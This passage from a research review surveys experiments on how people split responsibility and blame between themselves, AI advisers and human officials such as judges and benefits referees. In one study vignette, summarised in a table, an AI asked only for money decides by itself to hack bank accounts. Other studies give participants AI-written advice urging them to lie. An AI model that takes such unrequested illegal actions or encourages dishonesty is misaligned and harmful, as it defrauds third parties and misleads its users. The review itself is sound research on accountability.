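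Advice to lie led participants to report higher die rolls. Among those who did not know where their advice came from, reports averaged 4.59 after encouragement to lie from the AI system and 4.58 after the same encouragement from a human, compared with 3.98 for people who received no advice. Honest reports of a fair die would average 3.5. Telling participants whether a human or the AI system had written the advice made no significant difference to what they reported.

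Participants then divided responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). Those who knew the source gave the adviser an average of 28.3 if it was an AI system and 26.9 if it was a human. The confidence interval for this 1.3-point difference runs from about 4 points more for the human to 6 points more for the AI system, so a moderate difference in either direction looks unlikely. Observers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* assigned slightly more responsibility to the human adviser, but these advice-takers did not.

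People thus assigned more than a quarter of the responsibility for their own reports to a text they were free to ignore. Advice of either kind may make people feel less responsible, but there is no comparison figure because participants without advice did not answer the question. The scale may also have prompted people to share responsibility by offering the adviser as an option.

### Why the results differ

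The findings differ partly because people did not always have a real choice. In the drone study, people felt much less responsible when the system took away their last alternative, with no detectable drop before that. The managers in the Polish studies could reject the recommendation, and they felt more responsible with an AI system than with human advisers. People reporting a die roll could write down any number, and on average they assigned most of the responsibility to themselves.

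The choice account doesn't fully explain how observers assign responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 people read about an inappropriate legal decision. When the AI system only searched and organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the system drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject, the rating was 4.44. When the system did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors, it was 3.87. The larger drop was between the first two scenarios, where the reviewer kept full authority but no longer worked out the recommendation. Several features of the story changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of authority and effort. Still, it suggests that the drone study might have turned out differently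 if the AI system had taken over the analysis as well as some of the button presses.

Part of the explanation is also that the studies compared AI with different kinds of people. The studies that found people felt more responsible with AI compared it with working alongside other people. A human resources department has expertise and some authority, so a manager can plausibly claim to have relied on it. A colleague on a lending team may really have made the mistake. A shop clerk might be trying to sell a particular phone, and a customer who trusts one may feel foolish afterwards. That could explain why the study about a clerk was the only one in which people felt less responsible with a computer than with a human. In the die-rolling experiment, the human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and people felt no more or less responsible with AI.

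None of these human comparisons settles whether an AI tool reduces M for an official who used to decide alone. The drone study's six-action group comes closest, and it suggests that M changes little as long as the official still has alternatives. The findings on managers suggest that M might even rise for an official who used to rely on an experienced colleague's opinion and now relies on software.

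### What the ratings leave out

A rating of responsibility measures M only indirectly, because M has to be unpleasant enough to make a person avoid signing. Participants in the drone study could agree that they were responsible for the crash without minding much, since the drone existed only in a video. The phone study illustrates the problem, though it is too small to prove much. Responsibility for the choice appeared to differ between the website and the clerk, but guilt did not.

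People may also claim responsibility to look good. Nyilasy and colleagues checked for this in one experiment with a four-question scale of how favourably people present themselves. The gap between AI and human partners remained, though such a short scale can't detect everyone who wants to look good. People may also understate their responsibility. Leib and colleagues measured responsibility only after people had reported their die rolls, and they warn that some participants may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done.

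These findings are also hard to apply to refusal because the studies mostly measured how people felt after they had acted, and usually after something had gone wrong. The exception is the question of whether Gaczek and Leszczyński's managers would go ahead. An official deciding whether to sign can only guess how it will feel later, and may guess badly. Repetition could also matter. A participant in the drone study made ten decisions in one sitting, while a referee might approve drafts every working day for years. Poznań University of Economics and Business asks whether managers' heightened sense of responsibility will last once AI tools are no longer new.

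Finally, people who rate their responsibility higher do not necessarily act differently. Nyilasy and colleagues did not measure whether people who accepted more responsibility would report an error, apologise or compensate anyone. A loan officer who accepts 56 points of responsibility but still approves the next file obstructs superiors no more than one who accepts 45.

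## How observers split blame between a person and an AI system

An official can shift some of the blame for a bad decision to an AI tool only if outsiders blame the official less because they blame the tool. In experiments about private individuals and companies, participants were often willing to blame an AI system, but they blamed the human less in only some of these experiments. The reduction was clearest when the system had acted on its own rather than given advice.

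### An AI driving assistant and a mechanical one

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that AI advice can reduce the human's share of the blame. Each of 746 participants read one version of a story in which a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches from the right with priority. The driver's car has an AI assistant that is either inactive or active, and when active it communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some versions the cars crash, and in others the driver avoids the crash. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

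After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. Ratings were similar whether the assistant used voice or vibration. The inactive assistant serves as a no-advice baseline, which most studies lack, so this is fairly direct evidence that an AI adviser can lower the human's share of responsibility.

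The assistant reduced the driver's credit even more than the driver's blame. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised its own by 137. Working with an AI tool might likewise reduce an official's credit for good decisions more than their blame for bad ones.

In a follow-up experiment, 194 participants read the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI assistant but not with a mechanical device. The machine ratings support this, since the mechanical device's rating was 14 points lower when it was active. The driver ratings support it less well, since the driver's rating was 17 points lower when the device was active. The researchers treat this drop as no effect because it was not significant in their statistical model, but its confidence interval,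 about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero.

The AI assistant therefore lowered the driver's rating by only 11 points more than the mechanical device did. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals gives a range of about −4 to 26 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Any working warning system may lower the driver's rating somewhat. Some readers may also have blamed the driver in the baseline versions for driving with the system off, which would exaggerate both drops.

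Participants mostly described the AI assistant as a tool but still gave it some responsibility. This counts somewhat against the argument that people leave responsibility with the user because they see AI as a constrained tool.

### Blaming the AI without excusing the person

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues looked for signs that people use AI as a scapegoat. In their first experiment, 410 people saw photographs of 15 mushrooms and decided which to pick, with help from an app that classified each one as edible or not. They then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had recommended, which turned out to be poisonous. For about half the participants, the app also explained its classifications by highlighting the important parts of each photograph and showing similar pictures. The researchers thought an explanation might make it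 harder to blame the app, because the user would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake.

Participants who had seen explanations blamed the app less than those who had not (3.72 compared with 4.15 out of 7), but they did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53 compared with 5.34). A second experiment, with 501 people and three kinds of explanation, found no significant effect on either rating. The lower blame for the app in the first experiment may have been due to chance, or it may have depended on that experiment's combination of explanations.

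The second experiment is also a simple test of scapegoating. If people blame an app to spare themselves, those who blame it more should tend to blame themselves less. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, and with about 500 people, a true correlation stronger than roughly 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. On average, participants blamed themselves (4.74) about as much as the app (4.63). Those who blamed the app more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. Everyone in these experiments used the app and judged their own imagined mistake, so we can't tell from the results how much they would have blamed themselves without it, or how much a stranger would have blamed them.

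Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany to rate responsibility for a diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 6. In the story they read, a doctor checks an image of a patient's breast for a tumour, with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. Averaged over correct and incorrect diagnoses, participants gave the AI 1.78 and the colleague 3.49. They gave the doctor slightly more responsibility with the AI (5.22) than with the colleague (5.02). When the diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's rating was almost the same whether the doctor had followed bad AI advice or overridden good AI advice.

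The doctor always had an adviser, so the study doesn't show how participants would have rated a doctor who decided alone. But the scale's maximum was 6, so the AI could have lowered the doctor's rating by at most about 0.8 points.

When the adviser was an AI, some of the responsibility that a human adviser would have received went to other people. Participants held the hospital's management and the AI's developers more responsible than they held the management and the colleague's instructors when the adviser was human. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, similarly found that people considered AI experts less responsible than human ones and held programmers and sellers partly responsible instead. An AI adviser may therefore increase the blame on the organisation and the manufacturer without much reducing the blame on the person who made the decision.

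### Whether a humanlike AI takes more of the blame

People might excuse the human more if the AI seems to have a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with stories about companies and universities whose AI systems did something wrong. In one experiment, 101 participants read about a video company's AI that showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old, then divided the responsibility among five parties. Some read that the AI was called Tony, liked to play the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to Tony and 23.2% to the company. Participants who read about an AI without a name or personality assigned 5.8% to the AI and 29.5% to the company.

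This is only weak evidence of scapegoating. Joo used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-sided tests, neither difference would be statistically significant. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for Tony had to mean a smaller share for at least one other party.

Another of Joo's experiments removed that requirement and had 163 participants rate each party separately from 1 to 7. They read about an AI system that had put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored important news. Describing the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked Star Wars raised its rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating was also slightly higher with the humanlike AI (6.0 compared with 5.6), but that difference was not significant.

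The video story also included a team that made the final decision on whether videos were safe for children, the closest role to an approver in Joo's studies. The team's share of the blame was 30.1% with Tony and 31.0% without. A humanlike AI may have reduced the company's blame, but it did little to reduce blame for the people who were supposed to check the AI's output.

In Joo's remaining study, 180 participants divided responsibility for incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share, although its average share was only 7.8%. This link was weak at most among the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, perhaps because the researchers asked about AI systems the jurors used in daily life rather than the one in the story.

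Even people who blame an AI system may shift that blame to a person when money is at stake. Of the jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then ruled out the AI as a party and asked the jurors for new percentages of fault. In 16 of the 95 verdicts they compared, the user's share rose by clearly more than it would have if the juror had scaled up the remaining shares proportionally.

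### When a decision looks biased

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study published by MIT, found that people held a decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare that suggested racial bias. The reduction was about as large as with a human adviser, even though participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. MIT's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the ratings, so it is difficult to say how large the reduction was.

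Attribution theory may explain why AI advice helped more here than in the medical story. When a manager rejects a Black applicant, readers may suspect prejudice, and an algorithm's recommendation gives them another explanation. Readers have little reason to suspect that the doctor wanted to miss a tumour, so there is less of a bad motive for the AI's advice to explain away. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* fits this account. If this account is right, AI advice protects officials most when the public would otherwise suspect them of prejudice or spite.

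### When the AI system acts instead of advising

In most of the stories so far, a person made the final decision, but Carro and Lagnado studied an AI system that acts on its own decision. In their bank-hacking story, a user called Henry Brown asks only for money, and the AI decides by itself to steal it. The 50 participants in the first experiment blamed the AI more than Brown. The researchers then ran four more experiments, each with about 160 people, to find out which details produced this result. The table shows the average ratings out of 100 from those four experiments.

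| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Brown tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Brown mentions his plans, and the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the accounts, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |
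| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 |
| Brown asks for money, and an AI made of two parts chooses to hack | 28 | 70 and 79 |

How much observers blamed Brown depended mostly on whether he had chosen the crime. His blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI, rather than Brown, chose hacking as the method, and it did not fall further when the AI also chose the goal.

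When the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking, his position was closer to that of an approver who follows advice. Participants rated his blame at 87 if the AI had specifically told him to hack the accounts and 94 if it had only told him to make money. This difference is statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the 37-point drop in blame when the AI did the hacking and the user hadn't ordered it, compared with when he had.

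Participants' blame rating for Brown fell to 36 when the story added a developer who had skipped safety tests, and they rated the developer's blame at 82. The drop is surprising because this version also made Brown more careless. He went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, though the developer expected users to watch it. Participants seem to have paid less attention to his mistake because the developer was more culpable.

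Describing the AI as a language model that plans and a second component that carries out the plan lowered Brown's blame rating to 28, although no one's conduct had changed. The extra step may have made him seem further from the crime. When he had ordered the hacking himself, the same description did not lower his rating, which was 93.

The drops to 36 and 28 are less reliable than the other differences. They come from comparing separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the versions being compared. Participants in the later experiments were also about eight years older on average, and older people may judge users of AI differently.

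### A human and a machine that act independently

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, about harms to which a human and a machine both contributed while acting independently. The stories covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on whoever had broken a rule or standard than on whoever had complied, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other. A person can therefore be blamed less when a machine breaks a rule or standard, at least if the person wasn't responsible for supervising it.

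People may be less even-handed when a person and a machine share control. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes. Respondents blamed the human more. Sharing control is closer to the position of an approver, who is supposed to catch the adviser's errors. The approver's mistake also can't be independent of the adviser's, because the recommendation does no harm until the approver accepts it.

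### When the human's share falls

The human's share of blame seems to fall most when the person can no longer intervene. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gave 780 participants across two experiments a scenario in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority and the patient dies. A nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions, monitored them and could step in, or had no control once the hospital had deployed the system. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, and much less responsible in the third. In the first experiment, the difference was at least 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large.

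The AI system's rating was practically the same in all three versions, so participants evidently did not need to blame the AI more to blame the nurse less. The second experiment also varied whether the system responded to the right considerations and whether someone understood its limitations. Participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible when the system was poorly designed in these respects, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the nurse.

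Observers probably also blame a person more when they think he could have foreseen the harm. Carro and Lagnado asked participants how far Brown could have foreseen it. The average rating was 81 when he ordered the hacking, 42 when he asked only for money, 25 when the story included the negligent developer and 18 when the AI had two parts. The blame he received fell in the same order. But the researchers never changed foreseeability alone, for example by having someone warn Brown that the AI might break the law. Participants may have decided first that he was fairly innocent and then concluded that he could not have known.

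People sometimes blame a person even when that person was badly placed to prevent the harm. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment on crashes in partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the drivers, even though they recognised that automation had made drivers less able to avoid the crash. This suggests that a referee with five minutes per ruling could get less sympathy than the nurse with no control, because the public may notice that the referee could still say no.

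There is weaker evidence that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. In the second mushroom experiment, participants rated the app's free will at 1.8 out of 5 and still blamed it about as much as themselves. Seeing more of a mind in the app had almost no direct correlation with blaming it, although both correlated with thinking it was responsible for its actions. In Joo's experiments, describing the AI as humanlike raised blame for it but did not clearly reduce blame for the people checking its output.

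The Nevada referee's case doesn't fit any of these conditions well. The tool recommends a ruling but can't issue it. Its mistakes are foreseeable because tests had already found errors. It also drafts legal documents and doesn't chat about hobbies. A department that let the tool issue denials without a referee would come much closer to the stories in which people are excused, but it would have no referee to reject the tool's decisions.

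### What strangers' ratings can and can't show

Random assignment makes these experiments a good way to test whether a detail, such as an active driving assistant, changes people's judgments. The ratings are much less useful for predicting how much blame a real person would face, because a score of 87 out of 100 doesn't correspond to any particular number of complaints, angry articles or lost jobs.

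The stories also remove most of the uncertainty of a real case, because participants know what the AI recommended and who made the decision. In a dispute over benefits, the referee, the department and Google might each give a different account, and the claimant might never learn that the tool had recommended the denial. People who don't know an AI system was involved can't blame it. But if the department publicly blamed the software, some people who would have blamed the referee after reading a neutral account might blame the software instead.

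The questionnaires may encourage people to blame AI, because a participant asked to rate how much blame an AI assistant deserves might not otherwise have thought of blaming it. The effect of Joo's humanlike descriptions on the company's share of the blame also seemed to depend on the questionnaire's design, specifically on whether the shares had to add up to 100%.

The participants may not resemble the people whose opinions an official worries about. Longin and colleagues recruited theirs from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about two thirds had a university degree. Joo suggests that online samples are more comfortable with technology than the general public. None of the participants had lost an income or a relative because of the decision they judged, and most of the people they judged did not hold public office.

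Finally, rating someone's blame on a slider takes a few seconds and costs no money. A claimant who wants the referee disciplined has to file a complaint or hire a lawyer, and may do neither even if they are furious with the referee.

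## What observers will pay to punish

Economists use *costly punishment* experiments to test whether people will pay to penalise someone. Participants can give up some of their own money to reduce someone else's. A person who pays 40 pence to take £1.20 from a stranger gets nothing back, so the payment is better evidence of disapproval than a rating on a slider.

How much participants pay to punish depends on the experiment's method as well as on how strongly they disapprove. They may punish more than they would in ordinary life because they never have to face the person, or less because punishing reduces their own pay. Comparing amounts between experiments makes little sense because the price of punishing differs. One unit of the punisher's money removes three units from the person punished in one of the experiments below, five in another and up to seven in a third.

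### Punishing someone who followed advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* directly tests whether advice reduces costly punishment. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some chose without advice. Others first read a short text, by another participant or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, that urged them either to keep everything or to share.

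A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. If a decision-maker kept all 100 points and an evaluator spent 10, the payoffs were:

- decision-maker: 100 − (3 × 10) = 70 points, or £2.80
- evaluator: 70 − 10 = 60 points, or £2.40

The charity got nothing either way. Evaluators decided how many points to spend for each of the ten combinations of advice and choice, knowing that the researchers would carry out one decision for a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators. The table shows the average spent.

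| Advice | Decision-maker kept everything | Decision-maker shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| AI advice to keep everything | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| Human advice to keep everything | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| AI advice to share | 6.03 | 1.74 |
| Human advice to share | 6.21 | about 1.7 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 1.17, but its other results imply 1.71, so two digits have probably changed places.)

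Advice affected how harshly evaluators punished people who kept everything. Those advised to keep everything received about a fifth less punishment than those given no advice (4.34 compared with 5.41, averaging the two kinds of adviser). Those advised to share received 13% more than those given no advice (6.12).

Advice reduced a selfish decision-maker's punishment by a fifth, which was only about three points, or 13 pence. Even after punishment, someone who kept everything without advice ended up with about 84 points on average, compared with 54 for someone who shared. About a quarter of the evaluators (155 of 633) never punished anyone.

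Evaluators punished people almost equally whether the advice to be selfish came from a person or from GPT-4. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.34 points less punishment with the AI to 0.30 points more. Even at either end of that range, the difference would be only about a third of the reduction in punishment that advice produced. The results supported attribution theory's prediction that following advice would reduce punishment, but not its prediction that AI advice would protect people less than human advice would. They also did not support the abdication argument, since evaluators were more lenient towards people who had deferred to the advice.

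Before each decision, the evaluators had to answer questions about what the advice had recommended, who had written it and what the decision-maker had done, so they were unusually aware of the advice. Someone who reads about one bad ruling in a newspaper might barely notice that a tool recommended it, so the reduction may be smaller than a fifth in real cases. The questions also strengthen the finding that evaluators treated AI and human advice similarly, because they had just been reminded whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

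An official who refuses to follow an AI system's harmful recommendation is most like the people who shared despite advice to keep everything. Evaluators punished those people slightly more than people who shared without advice (about 2.2 points compared with 1.9). In the model of refusal, this would be a small increase in R, the blame for refusing. This reaction is much weaker than the one Surden feared, although ignoring the advice harmed nobody in this experiment.

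### Why ratings and payments can differ

Although evaluators held a human adviser about two points out of 100 more responsible than an AI adviser, they did not punish people less for following the human's selfish advice. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Evaluators may have thought the person who followed the AI was more responsible, but not by enough to justify spending more of their own money. Some may have answered the responsibility question in the way they thought sounded best. The responsibility scale also drew attention to the adviser, because evaluators had to divide responsibility between the adviser and the decision-maker, whereas they could punish only the decision-maker. The pattern of responsibility ratings was similar among people who punished and people who never did, so it did not come only from participants who were unwilling to pay.

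The responsibility ratings and the punishment payments may not conflict, because both are compatible with the same small difference between AI and human advisers. With human advisers, evaluators gave the adviser about 22 points more responsibility when the decision-maker followed selfish advice than when the decision-maker ignored generous advice, and they spent 1.9 points less on punishment. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, which would hardly matter in practice to the person punished. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of one point, so they could have missed an effect this small.

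### Handing over the decision

An approver who takes advice still makes the final choice. Economists have found that delegating that choice to another person or a machine can reduce punishment by much more than a fifth.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points equally, or choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to A and player B and one point each to the other two players. A could also let B choose the split. One of the two players disadvantaged by the unfair split could then spend a point to remove up to seven points from the others.

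When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, since 56% of A players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Another group of students played the game ten times, and the players who lost out did not become harsher on A for delegating.

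In another version, A could leave the decision to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. If it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Leaving the decision to the die therefore reduced A's punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two thirds.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a formula for responsibility. A player is responsible to the extent that their move made the unfair outcome more likely:

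responsibility = increase in probability due to the player / total increase due to all players

Suppose the players at first expect a 20% chance of an unfair split, which rises to 40% when A delegates and to 100% when B chooses the unfair split. A added 20 percentage points and B added 60, so A bears a quarter of the responsibility and B bears three quarters. The formula leaves out chance events, on the grounds that only people can be responsible. The formula accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's move was and 21% for one based only on the outcome.

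The formula was not designed for advice, but it suggests why observers might excuse an approver who nearly always agrees with the adviser. Suppose the Nevada claimant's chance of a wrongful denial was 10% before the tool made its recommendation and 90% afterwards. The referee's signature would raise it from 90% to 100%, only 10 of the 90 percentage points added in total, so the referee would bear about 11% of the responsibility. If observers treated the tool like a die, the referee would bear all of it. The evaluators in the advice experiment reduced punishment by only a fifth even when the adviser was human, so they seem to have given the final choice far more weight than it has in the first calculation.

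Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that even a completely passive intermediary can reduce punishment. In one design, as Bartling and Fischbacher describe it, a player could keep $10 rather than share it with a poorer recipient, or could take the money from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. An onlooker punished the player less for going through the intermediary, even though the recipient got nothing either way. This is troubling when an official has software carry out a decision the official has effectively already made.

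*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether a third person's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers matched the algorithm's error rate to the participants'. The third person could raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

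When a wrong answer cost that person the bonus, delegators in the algorithm group received an average of 12.96 units if the algorithm had made the mistake and 8.53 if they had made it themselves. In the group with human delegates, the averages were 8.26 if the delegate had made the mistake and 7.29 if the delegator had. Only the gap in the algorithm group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

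The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap was significant in one group and not in the other, but this does not show that the two gaps differ, and the researchers did not test whether they do. A rough calculation from the published results puts the difference between the gaps at 3.5 units, with a range of about −2 to 9, so it could easily be due to chance. All four averages were positive, so delegators on average got a smaller reward after a failure, not a fine. The people who set these rewards did not pay for them, so the experiment did not measure costly punishment.

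Participants did not take much advantage of whatever protection the algorithm offered. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. However, Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated to AI.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Feier and colleagues seem to contradict Bartling and Fischbacher, who found that a human delegate gave people more protection from punishment than a die did. In Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich experiment, the delegate had deliberately chosen an unfair split, and the players who lost out could punish the delegate instead. In Feier and colleagues' German experiment, the delegate had only made a mistake on a puzzle and could not be punished. A human delegate may protect people more when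 the delegate can be blamed for the harm than when the harm results from an honest mistake.

### How much this applies to officials

None of these experiments combines advice with an error, as the Nevada referee's case does. In the advice experiment, the decision-maker took money that could have gone to a charity, whereas a referee has little to gain from signing a wrong denial. The one-fifth reduction might be smaller for an official who made a mistake, or larger if observers thought the tool's error was hard to spot.

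Merz and Terrucha, in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, used a game in which a decision-maker can mean well and still produce an unfair result. In their preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome, and when the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between human and AI decision-makers. But the experiment compared a human with an AI system that decided in the human's place, so it does not show how people would treat a human who relied on an AI system.

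The stakes were also much lower than in public life. An evaluator in the advice experiment could spend at most 80 pence to take up to £2.40 from someone who had no official duties. By contrast, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* cites fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI-generated material. Lawyers are supposed to check what they submit to a court, and a referee who signs a tool's draft has a similar duty. But the paper also cites a study of everyday life in which people were less likely to confront more powerful wrongdoers, which would favour officials.

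People may also punish someone just for relying on AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) offered workers a £1 bonus for correctly counting the pictures in five grids. Some workers could look up a language model's answers, which were always correct. A representative sample of 491 people in Britain could then pay to destroy part of a worker's bonus. They destroyed about 10% of the bonus when the worker had no access to the model, and 36% when the worker had used the model for every count.

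Nobody had suffered any harm, and the evaluators seem to have objected to workers earning money without effort. They rated heavier users of the model as lazier, and evaluators who thought a worker was lazy tended to destroy more of the bonus. The study had no comparison group of workers who got the answers from another person, so any shortcut might have provoked the same reaction. Still, a referee who approves a ruling in five minutes could meet some of this resentment, as well as any leniency that comes from following the tool's advice.

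## Whom the public blames when judges and agencies rely on AI

Judges and benefits officials exercise power on the public's behalf, so the public may expect them to think for themselves whatever a machine recommends. Experiments on blame have produced conflicting results. American participants blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm than for deciding alone, but Chinese participants blamed government authorities less for an error when AI had contributed to it.

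### A judge who followed an algorithm

The probation experiment by Ozer and colleagues tests whether AI advice protects an individual official from blame. In every version, a judge releases a repeat drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian. The researchers registered three predictions before they looked at the data. They expected following the algorithm to reduce blame and overriding it to increase blame, as Surden's argument implies. They also expected a probation officer's advice to protect the judge about as well as an algorithm's, and advice from both to protect the judge better than advice from either alone.

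They tested these predictions on two samples that resembled the US population, with 923 people (after dropping the 38% who failed attention checks) and 1,842 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge who followed the algorithm received about 9 points more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overrode it received about 6 points more. Following both the algorithm and the probation officer added 5.3 points, the smallest increase in any version with advice.

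As the researchers predicted, overriding the algorithm raised blame, but following it raised blame at least as much. Following drew 3 points more blame than overriding, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes gives a range from about 2 points more blame for overriding to 8 points more for following. A judge who cared only about avoiding public blame would have had little reason to prefer either option.

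Blame also didn't differ significantly by whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both. A human adviser raised blame by a similar amount, so participants weren't just reacting to the judge's trust in a machine. This counts somewhat against attribution theory and the argument that people see AI as a constrained tool, since both imply more blame for following an AI than for following a human.

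Lima and colleagues found something similar when they asked about the adviser instead of the judge. In their first survey, 200 people each read about eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with bail advice from either an AI program or a human judge. Participants rated the AI and human advisers about equally blameworthy, and about equally responsible for causing the outcome and compensating those harmed. They gave the human adviser more responsibility for the task itself, such as having the authority and skills to protect the defendant's rights. The similar blame ratings give less reason to expect that a human adviser would take more blame away from the judge than an AI would. But participants never rated the judge, and the researchers designed the survey to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed small ones.

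The extra blame in the probation experiment may not matter in practice. Participants who read about a judge with an adviser were no less likely to say they would vote for the judge in an election. Many American judges face elections, and they may care more about votes than about how much people blame them in a survey.

The advice raised blame more among participants who identified strongly with the Republican Party, whether the judge followed the algorithm or overrode it. Participants who trusted algorithms seemed to blame the judge less for following one, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Age, gender, race and education made no detectable difference to how participants reacted to the advice.

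Participants also had some reason to think the judge was right to rely on the algorithm, because the story said that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had developed it. The Nevada referee's reliance on AI would be harder to defend, because that tool had cited the wrong law in tests. Ozer and colleagues warn that the versions with advice differed from the version without it in wording as well as content, and that participants may have been sensitive to how the story presented the advice.

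### People who trust experts

When the researchers repeated the experiment in March 2022 with 1,423 people, they kept only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. Neither following nor overriding the algorithm significantly raised blame. Judging from the published figures, following it added only 2 or 3 points. By a rough calculation that allows for chance, the true effect is between 2 points less blame and 7 points more, so a large reduction in blame looks unlikely.

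This time, the researchers also asked participants how much they distrusted seven types of experts. When the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting people blamed the judge about 17% less, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. Trust in experts made almost no difference when the judge decided alone.

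Only the minority of the sample with very high trust blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone. Most of the others seem to have thought rejecting the advice was reasonable. Surden's worry about the judge who overrides a risk score may therefore apply to some observers but not to the average citizen.

Whose blame an official worries about depends on the job. An elected judge has to worry about voters in general, while a benefits referee may worry more about a department head who chose the AI tool and presumably trusts it. The experiment didn't test how superiors react, but it suggests that a referee could reasonably fear blame for overriding the tool even if the public wouldn't mind.

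### Evidence that people see following as abdication

Ozer and colleagues tested two explanations for why following an algorithm might increase blame. One was that advice raises expectations, so people are more disappointed when the judge gets it wrong. People who expected the judge to decide correctly did assign more blame, but expectations were no higher when the judge had followed the algorithm, so they can't explain the extra blame.

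The evidence was better for the other explanation, perceived abdication. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the decision should have reflected the judge's own evaluation. Those who said so blamed the judge more. Multiplying the strengths of these two links, as with autonomy in the bank experiment, gives 1.7 points of extra blame out of 100, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.0.

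The researchers put this at about 66% of the total effect of following the algorithm, which makes the total about 2.6 points. The 66% is a large share of a small effect that was not itself statistically significant.

Participants' beliefs about whose evaluation the decision actually reflected showed a similar pattern. Neither belief helped explain how much participants blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm, as expected, since that judge had clearly not handed the decision over.

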